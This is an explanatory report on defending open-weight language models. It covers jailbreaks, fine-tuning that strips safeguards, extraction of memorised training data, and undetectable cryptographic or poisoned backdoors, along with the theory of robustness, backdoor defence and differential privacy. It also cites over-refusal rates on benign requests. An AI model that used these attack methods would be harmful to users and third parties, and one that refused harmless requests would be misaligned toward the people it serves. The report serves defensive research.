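# Adversarial training, differential privacy and backdoor removal as default protections for open-weight AI models, and what they cost

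## Open-weight models, the threats they face and the three protections

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model, which responds to text with text, has billions of them. They start as random values. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of writing, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, facts, some skill at programming and some whole passages of the training text. Developers call this first and most expensive stage pretraining.

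Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a form of fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can use the same procedure to remove the refusals.

Inkling, an open-weight model that the AI developer Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. Hugging Face, which runs the main site where developers publish open models, puts Inkling's training data at 45 trillion tokens in *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Anyone can download the weights. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's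 definition of open-source AI asks for. "Open-weight" is therefore the more accurate term for most of them, and someone who downloads a model usually cannot check what it was trained on.

The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the hacking ability of the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

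### What open release takes away from the defender

A company that serves a closed model can also defend it by filtering what users type and what the model writes back, watching for patterns of abuse, suspending accounts, and replacing the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why few of these defences work for open weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, which will help honest users avoid accidents, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch the filter off. The developer also cannot see what happens on that machine, so it cannot detect misuse, and it has no account to suspend. Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence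 expressly forbade.

Developers also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.AI.

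More people also handle open models. One group trains the base model, another fine-tunes it, and a third compresses the result and uploads it, often from a different country. Any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, and it is then hard to tell who was responsible or how widely a given version has spread.

Tampering is the main problem for protections inside the weights. It means changing a released model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output) to alter its behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

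All this favours the attacker. The developer has one chance to defend the model, before release, and has to guess which attacks will come. Attackers can then study the defence, try as many times as they like, and use methods that may not have existed at release. Only one attacker has to succeed, because others can use the result. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users then download without needing any skill. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same problems, Casper estimated that people had fine-tuned about 7,000 models on Hugging Face expressly to have no safeguards.

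Running and retraining a model the size of Inkling takes a great deal of hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of the largest models to come from well-resourced actors, at least until one of them republishes the altered weights. Public weights also help defenders. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, researchers learned much of what they know about how shallow refusals are only because they could study open models directly.

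### Four threats

Several quite different attacks pass under the name of misuse, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

The simplest threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. It leaves the weights unchanged. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but anyone who has a model's weights can run an automated search for jailbreaks offline instead of guessing through a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

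Tampering changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is the best-studied form, though Casper and colleagues also list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models and storing the weights at lower precision. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often fail to detect this.

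Training data extraction instead targets the text the model learned from. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data nearly word for word. If those passages include medical notes or private messages, a patient attacker may be able to recover them from the published weights, exposing people who may never have used the model.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it adds a security hole. An attacker somewhere in the supply chain poisons the training data or alters the weights before the victim downloads the model. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, because the model behaves well on every input that lacks the trigger.

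### Three protections

Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well under attacks generated against it during training. The trainer searches for a change to the input that makes the current model misbehave, adjusts the weights so that the model behaves properly on the altered input, and then repeats the search against the updated model. In latent adversarial training, the attack perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input text, so the trainer does not have to find the exact words of a jailbreak. Some researchers have also simulated tampering during training, although Casper and colleagues note that each effort covered only a narrow class of tampering.

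Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that any one training example has only a limited effect on the trained model. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, computes how each example would shift the weights (its gradient), limits the size of that shift, and adds random noise to the combined result. Smaller values of two parameters, epsilon and delta, mean a stronger guarantee. Because the guarantee applies to the weights themselves, it still holds when the attacker has them.

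Model sanitisation means treating a model to remove backdoors or other planted behaviour before release or use. Some methods try to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger and train the model to ignore it. Others retrain or prune the model without knowing the trigger, hoping to remove the hidden behaviour. Testers judge the result by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the trigger still produces the unwanted behaviour. Both the original developer and downstream users can sanitise a model, whereas nobody can add differential privacy to a finished model.

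| Threat | What the attacker does | Who bears the harm | Protection aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile prompts | Writes an input that gets past the refusals | Mostly third parties | Adversarial training |
| Tampering | Changes the weights or activations after release | Mostly third parties | None directly; some forms of adversarial training simulate it |
| Extraction of training data | Recovers memorised text from the model | People whose data the developer used | Differential privacy |
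| Planted backdoors | Inserts hidden behaviour before the user gets the model | The user and the user's customers | Model sanitisation |

Protection against one threat is no evidence of protection against another. A model trained with differential privacy can be as easy to jailbreak as any other, and a model without backdoors may still output someone's address from its training data. None of the three protections specifically addresses tampering, the threat most particular to open weights. Tampering can also undo protections against other threats, because an attacker who fine-tunes a model may remove both its refusals and the effects of adversarial training.

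These methods were also not designed to remove dangerous knowledge, such as what a model may have learned about making pathogens. Adversarial training teaches a model to withhold an answer even when given adversarial prompts, but the answer may still be in the weights. Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any single document, while scientific principles appear in thousands of them. Sanitisation looks for behaviour that somebody planted, but a model can learn hazardous biology from ordinary training data.

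Unlike the three protections, filtering aims to limit what a model knows, by leaving hazardous text out of the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats filtering as the state of the art for keeping models benign under modification. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, a filtered model can still use a textbook pasted into its prompt, and Casper and colleagues mention one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, that proved ineffective. Still, a developer worried mainly about biological weapons probably has more to gain from filtering than from any of the three protections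 in the table.

### What "default" means

A protection is a default when developers apply it to every release without a case-by-case decision. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses the term for a model's behaviour rather than a developer's practice. In that sense, a model is safe "by default" if it is safe as shipped, before anyone tries to make it unsafe. Such a model can easily become unsafe when someone tampers with it.

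The alternative to a default is to decide release by release. Thinking Machines takes that approach, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. Tse and colleagues combine the two. They ask for baseline safety practices even from low-risk models, then sort releases into green, yellow and red zones with stricter treatment as the risk rises. (The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, Özcan and colleagues report, likewise advises core safety measures for all of them.)

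There are reasonable arguments for and against applying these protections to every open-weight model by default. A model well below the frontier adds little risk, and Tse and colleagues think lighter measures are enough for it, so a demanding default would burden many developers for small gains. On the other hand, nobody can correct a mistaken judgement about a model's risk after release, and small increases in risk can add up across many releases that each looked acceptable alone. Much depends on how much burden a protection adds. If it adds almost none, it can be a default even if it seldom matters, but a demanding protection needs to be justified for the models that need it least.

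### Three kinds of cost

The cost in performance is the easiest to see. A protected model may score lower on benchmarks of reasoning, coding or factual knowledge. It may also over-refuse, that is, turn down harmless requests. Figures that Thinking Machines published with Inkling show how far models can differ on this. On a safety test called FORTRESS, Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on adversarial requests and only 55.1% on benign ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% and 98.5%. If higher is better on both parts, as seems to be the intention, Claude resisted most attacks and failed many harmless users, and DeepSeek did roughly the reverse. GPT 5.6 Sol managed 82.4% and 98.1%, so the trade-off is not a fixed one. (Claude and GPT are closed models, and safeguards outside their weights may account for part of these scores.)

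Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. In the forward pass, the model computes its prediction with about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that the backward pass computes one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the activations, and each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The estimate there leaves out an operation called attention, typically less than a tenth of the total for the models in that paper. Where a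 model uses only part of its network for each token, as Inkling does, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters. Inkling's 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens therefore come to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴.

The extra compute a protection needs depends on how much it multiplies the compute of ordinary training and, to a very large degree, on which stage of training it applies to. Suppose that adversarial training takes ten steps of searching for an attack before each update of the weights. Each search step needs the forward pass and only the activation half of the backward pass, or about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Ten steps plus the ordinary update take 46 FLOP, nearly eight times the 6 that normal training needs. That increase would be prohibitive across all of Inkling's pretraining, but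 in a fine-tuning run of one billion tokens it would add less than 0.02% to total training compute. Differential privacy has less room for such savings because its guarantee covers only the data on which the developer runs DP-SGD. To protect the pretraining data, a developer has to use the extra compute throughout pretraining.

Complexity is harder to quantify. It covers the extra choices a developer must make, the tests that show whether a protection worked, and the engineering needed to fit it into a training system already tuned for speed. The developer has to decide how strong the simulated attacks should be, what epsilon is acceptable, or which kinds of trigger to look for, and a poor choice can leave a protection that does little in practice. Testing adds work of its own because a safeguard that holds against one form of tampering may fail against another, and Casper and colleagues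 say that researchers do not yet know in general which attacks a tester must try and which are redundant. A large company can absorb this work, but for a small team releasing a modest model, it could well outweigh the other two burdens.

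## What theory proves about hostile inputs and hidden backdoors

Testers usually do not know which attacks to try on a model before release. A proof would be very useful to a developer because it can cover every attack of some kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But each proof rests on assumptions about the model, the data or the attacker, and most theorems on hostile inputs concern image classifiers (models that sort pictures into categories) or something simpler. How much a theorem matters for an open-weight language model depends on whether its assumptions hold for that model.

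### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's aim as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over c in S of L(θ, x + c, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x is an input such as an image, and y is its correct label. L is the loss, which is large when the model's answer is wrong, and E is the average over the data. For each input, the attacker looks in the set S of allowed changes for the change c that makes the loss largest when added to x. The trainer looks for weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

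The appeal of the formula is that it names no particular attack. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. The difficulty is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), for the case where S lets each pixel change by at most a fixed budget b:

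1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. If a pixel has moved more than b from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps in all.
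6. Update the weights so that the model gives the original, correct label for the altered image.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they used K = 7 and a budget of 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used K = 40 and a budget of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Nothing guarantees that PGD finds the true maximum. The evidence that it comes close is experimental. Searches from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The attack used in training must also be reasonably thorough. When they trained with a single large step instead of PGD, the network learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Theory only partly supports the weight update in step 6, because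 the theorem that justifies it (Danskin's) assumes exact maxima and smoother functions than real networks compute.

Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. The larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% and 45.8%, compared with 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Small networks did much worse, and some that were accurate after ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

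Each of the K attack steps in adversarial training takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. If every pass takes the same compute, adversarial training takes K + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training, or 8 times for CIFAR-10 and 41 times for MNIST. With the earlier count of 4 operations per parameter for an attack step and 6 for an update, the multiplier falls to 1 + 2K/3, or about 5.7 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST. Adversarial training also needs a larger network, which increases the compute further.

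The formula is harder to apply to language models. For images, "at most 8 units per pixel" is a crude but workable definition of a small change. But a jailbreak may rewrite the whole prompt, and there is no agreed definition of S that covers all jailbreaks. Text also consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot make fractional changes to it. Latent adversarial training avoids this second problem by letting c be a change to the model's internal activations.

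### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could be a fault of the method, or it could be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a case in which no method can avoid such a drop.

In their artificial data, each point has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the standard deviation to 1/√d. With η = 3/√d, the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses only the average's sign is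 right more than 99% of the time.

The attacker may shift every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06 with 10,000 weak features. That is far too little to flip the strong feature. But shifting each weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label changes its mean from η·y to −η·y, so the weak features look exactly as they would if the other label were correct.

The bound on accuracy under this attack takes only a few lines. For any classifier, let u be the chance that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree, and v the chance that it follows the strong feature when they disagree (both averaged over the two labels). On clean data the weak features indicate the correct label. With probability p the strong feature does too, and the classifier errs with chance u. With probability 1 − p the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier errs by following it, which has chance v:

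ordinary error = p·u + (1 − p)·v

Under attack the weak features indicate the wrong label. With probability p the strong feature is still right, and the classifier is correct only if it follows it. With probability 1 − p everything points the wrong way, and the classifier is correct only if it contradicts all of it:

accuracy under attack = p·v + (1 − p)·u

Multiplying the ordinary error by p/(1 − p) gives p·v + [p²/(1 − p)]·u. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack. Therefore

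robust accuracy ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × ordinary error

A stronger attacker could only lower the classifier's accuracy under attack. For p = 0.95, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 1% ordinary error is right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one with 4% error at most 76%. At 5% error the bound reaches 95%, which a classifier achieves by using the strong feature alone. Raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers the maximum accuracy under attack from 95% to 19%, and more training data does not change this.

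Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but cut ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. Mixing clean images into the training brought ordinary accuracy back up to 84.7% but lowered accuracy under attack to 37.6%. With very few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

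### Replies to the theorem

The algebra is undisputed, but researchers disagree about whether real data resemble the toy data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that the two classes in the toy example overlap, because normal distributions extend infinitely in both directions, and argue that classes of real images do not. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for such data a classifier exists with perfect accuracy even when an attacker can move each input by up to r.

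The classifier in the proof assigns each input to the class with the closest member. If an attacker changes an image of a dog by less than r, the result is still within r of a dog image and more than r from any image in another class, so the classifier still labels it a dog.

They then measured the separation between classes in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart (pixels run from 0 to 1), while the usual attack budget is 0.031. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the gap was 0.094 against the same budget, after they set aside three duplicate or very noisy images. On this evidence, making a model robust need not make it less accurate on such images.

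That proof shows that a good classifier exists, but building the one it describes would require knowing where every possible dog picture lies, which nobody does. When Yang and colleagues tested the available training methods, they still found a trade-off. Ordinary training reached 93.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and adversarial training reached 83.5%. They attribute this to poor generalisation, since the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting, narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also reports the trade-off on CIFAR-10. In both sizes of network tested, putting more weight on robustness raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy.

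Two other replies are narrower. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that, for a linear model of data without noise, robust self-training gives robustness with no loss of standard accuracy. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the shifted points in the toy example are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition, but acknowledges that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

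*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an ordinary one, which would help explain poor generalisation. The proof uses two classes whose members scatter around opposite centres in d dimensions, with noise chosen so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error. If the classifier must also withstand a small fixed change to every feature, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, so quadrupling the number of features doubles it. With far fewer examples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better than guessing under attack.

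However, the result depends on the kind of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value can learn robustly from very few examples. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which probably explains some of the early success on them. With enough data, a classifier can be both accurate and robust in the setting of Schmidt and colleagues, but no amount of data makes this possible in the setting of Tsipras and colleagues.

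Developers of language models need to know whether harmful and harmless requests are well separated. Nobody has measured this separation the way Yang and colleagues did for images, and there is reason to doubt it exists, since a toxicology student and a poisoner can type exactly the same question. Where the two kinds of request overlap, no training method can refuse one and answer the other, so a model will inevitably refuse some harmless requests or answer some harmful ones. If the two kinds differ clearly and the attacker has only disguised a request, Yang and colleagues' argument suggests that a model could in principle resist without losing anything.

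### Behaviour that training makes rare but not impossible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address jailbreaks directly. They treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture of two components:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

The theorem applies to a model that is a weighted mix of two components, P₋, which produces the unwanted behaviour, and P₊, which behaves well. The weight of P₋ before anyone types a prompt is α, which refusal training makes small. If α is above zero, however small, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost exactly like P₋.

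The mechanism is ordinary Bayesian updating. A prompt that is much likelier under P₋ than under P₊ is evidence for P₋, and the model's continuation shifts accordingly. On average, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^β, where β measures how different the two components are. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and a length of

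(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/t) + ln 4]

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour score within t of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to +1.

In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts α between about one in 65 million and one in ten trillion, and β at 5 to 20. For the rarest case, with β = 10 and t = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between three and four sentences. Making the behaviour another million times rarer adds fewer than one and a half sentences. The theorem is discouraging because even training that greatly lowers the probability of a behaviour only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to produce it.

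Some of the theorem's assumptions are stronger than they look. It needs the model's distribution to contain a bad component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good component by at least β per sentence, however long the text already is. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the parts may not meet these conditions. A model that became more guarded as a conversation turned hostile might have no such bad component. Adversarial training aims to produce roughly this behavior, so the theorem does not rule out its success.

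Wolf and colleagues could not extract real components from a model either, so their stand-in for P₋ was a copy of Llama 2 13B trained to show the unwanted behaviour. Using this copy, they got the original chat model to show the behaviour after about three sentences, as their fitted values predicted, although some of its replies still tried to avoid it. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which can appear in every sentence. Dangerous technical help is different, because a model may adopt a villain's tone and still give a useless answer, and the theorem covers behaviour only in the next sentence. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, while a defender may be content if such a prompt is hard to find.

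Safety training may have a drawback that developers could overlook. The chat model's β was about five times that of the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem extends to two common safeguards. If the developer puts a fixed safety prompt in front of every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the safety prompt's length. If the system draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (ln n)/β more sentences, which is less than half a sentence for n = 100 and β = 10. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out both safeguards.

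### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The person running a model may be the attacker when prompts are hostile, but is usually the victim of a backdoor, with access to the weights and good reason to inspect them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such inspection can reveal a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

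Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The company adds a small component to the model that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, and seeing earlier triggered inputs does not help them forge a new one.

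No amount of ordinary testing will reveal the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. Someone who inspects the model's weights may still notice its signature checker, which they did not try to hide.

Their second backdoor stays hidden even when the weights are inspected, but it works only for very simple models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose features the training algorithm picks at random and never adjusts. The company follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the features from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and adding this secret to any input flips the model's answer. Telling such a network from one trained honestly would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A version for another type of one-layer network relies on a different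 hardness assumption. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the company has altered it can work out the secret and reuse it.

Suppose an ideal training method of this simple kind produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A dishonest trainer could produce a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient test could tell it apart from the honest classifiers. A robustness certificate based only on examining the finished weights is therefore worth little if the trainer is untrustworthy.

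Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways round this, none of them complete:

- The trainer could prove cryptographically that it carried out the training as prescribed. The proof costs considerably more than the training, and the random numbers need to be beyond suspicion too. It suits a company that merely supplies computing power better than one that supplies the expertise.
- The user could fine-tune the model in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Against a careful attacker this can fail completely. They prove that anyone can rewrite any neural network as another of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves exactly as it is, whatever the new training data. (A user would presumably notice that nothing was changing.)
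- The user could add random noise to each input, run the model several times and average the answers. This neutralises any backdoor whose changes to the input are much smaller than the noise, even if the model is malicious throughout. More noise means less accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes.

Averaging over noise happens each time the model runs, so an attacker who has the weights and wants to misuse the model could switch the averaging off. This matters less for backdoors, because the defence protects the user, who therefore has a reason to keep it on.

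### When a defender can win

The constructions above show that there are some backdoors no efficient detector can find. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines the more general question of which kinds of function can be defended. It uses a game in which the attacker picks a backdoored function from some class, using a strategy that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. The defender then sees inputs one at a time and must flag the trigger when it arrives.

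If the defender has unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it, which means working out a function in the class from examples. With realistic limits on computation, defence is strictly easier than learning, so some functions that are impractical to learn can still be defended. But defence is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it computes the same results while hiding how. Large neural networks can represent very complex programs, so no defence can work for all of them. This result describes the worst case, and an ordinary developer's model may be far from it.

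The worst case assumes that the attacker can choose the function freely, but many attackers cannot. Someone who adds poisoned examples to a training set has to rely on training to install the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, then the training run that installs the backdoor has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could rerun the same training and learn the rule too. Training cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner.

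Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with triggers made of 16 numbers. In one version, the secret was a single position in the sequence, and the backdoor activated if the number there was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's model separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule mixed all the numbers with secret weights, as some cryptographic systems do. Attacker and defender both scored about 50%, which is chance. The models had partly memorised the poisoned examples (82% to 87%) but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

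The defender in this result needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest part to get. Kaneko tried to find them using only the model, by searching for inputs likely to set off a backdoor. The recovered examples worked as well as true ones when the trigger required one or two particular strings, but most runs failed within the 10,000 samples allowed when ten strings all had to appear. Recovering the trigger rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor or removing it.

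Kaneko's theorem is therefore somewhat reassuring about poisoned web data, but not about a malicious uploader, who can edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites one construction, by Draguns and colleagues, that writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can sometimes provably remove a backdoor without detecting it or finding its trigger, even when the backdoor is undetectable and they have no access to the weights. The techniques build on random self-reducibility, the property that one can compute a function's value at a chosen point from its values at random points.

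Linear functions are the simplest example. To find f(x), pick a random r, query the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract. Neither query alone reveals anything about x, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. If the model is right on most inputs, repeating this with fresh random numbers and combining the answers gives the correct value with high probability.

This works because the correct answers have a property that the attacker cannot change, so it applies only where such a property is known. A physical quantity may depend roughly linearly on measurements, but nobody knows of a comparable structure for the right reply to a prompt, and prompts and replies cannot be added and subtracted like numbers. Practical methods for sanitising language models therefore lack such a guarantee.

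### Which results reach language models

Some of these theorems hold for models of any size and others only for small, artificial cases.

| Result | What it covers | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Any model with gradients, for a stated set of input changes | The formula applies; the evidence that PGD solves it comes from images |
| Robustness against accuracy (Tsipras and colleagues) | One artificial data distribution, any classifier | Not covered |
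| Both achievable on separated data (Yang and colleagues) | Any data with well-separated classes | Only if the same separation holds for text |
| Robustness needs more data (Schmidt and colleagues) | Artificial data, any learning algorithm | Not covered |
| Rare behaviour stays promptable (Wolf and colleagues) | Text distributions with a persistently bad component | Covered, if the assumption holds |
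| Backdoors hidden from testing (Goldwasser and colleagues (2022)) | Any classifier | Proved for classifiers, not for text generation |
| Backdoors hidden from inspection (Goldwasser and colleagues (2022)) | Networks with one hidden layer | Not covered |
| No efficient defence (Christiano and colleagues) | Function classes that support obfuscation | Covered in the worst case only |
| Poisoned labels cannot hide a rule (Kaneko) | Any model backdoored only through labels | Covered, and tested up to 9 billion parameters |
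| Removal without detection (Goldwasser and colleagues (2024)) | Tasks whose correct answers have a suitable structure | No known application to open-ended text |

None of the results on hostile inputs covers tampering. Wolf and colleagues assume that the weights stay frozen after training, and the budgets in the image theorems limit changes to pixels. The min-max formula would still make sense if S contained changes to the weights, but the attacker would then be searching among billions of parameters with no natural limit on the size of a change. Fine-tuning can also take thousands of steps, compared with seven for PGD. No theorem here shows that a trainer can solve that problem, even approximately, so evidence for tamper resistance has to come from experiments.

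## What differential privacy guarantees and why it costs accuracy

Differential privacy is the only one of the three protections with a proof that still holds after an attacker changes the weights, because the proof is about the training run that produced them. But the guarantee is narrower than the name suggests, and it limits how well a model can learn anything that appears only once in its training data.

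### Epsilon, delta and an observer's odds

A survey method from the social sciences shows how differential privacy works. Each person asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully, and if it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes say "yes" three quarters of the time and everyone else says it one quarter of the time, so a "yes" only triples the odds that the person's true answer is yes. Over thousands of answers the coin flips average out, and the researcher can estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes.

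Differential privacy puts the same kind of limit on a whole training run. In the standard definition, which Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to DP-fy ML*, D and D′ are two training sets that are identical except that one has a single extra record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

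Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

For a language model, a result is a complete set of weights. Suppose someone has the weights and wants to know whether a certain record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, their odds after studying the weights are their earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of getting those weights with and without the record. With ε = 2, that ratio is at most e², or about 7.4, ignoring δ. Someone who initially saw a 1% chance that the record was included can therefore reach at most 7%, and someone who started at 50% can reach at most 88%.

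The factor grows very quickly with ε. At ε = 8 it is almost 3,000, enough to raise an observer's confidence from 1% to 97%. Ponomareva and colleagues note that people usually choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to about 10 in deep learning, where the factor is 22,000. Real attacks may be much less successful than the bound allows, but the formal guarantee at that level is weak.

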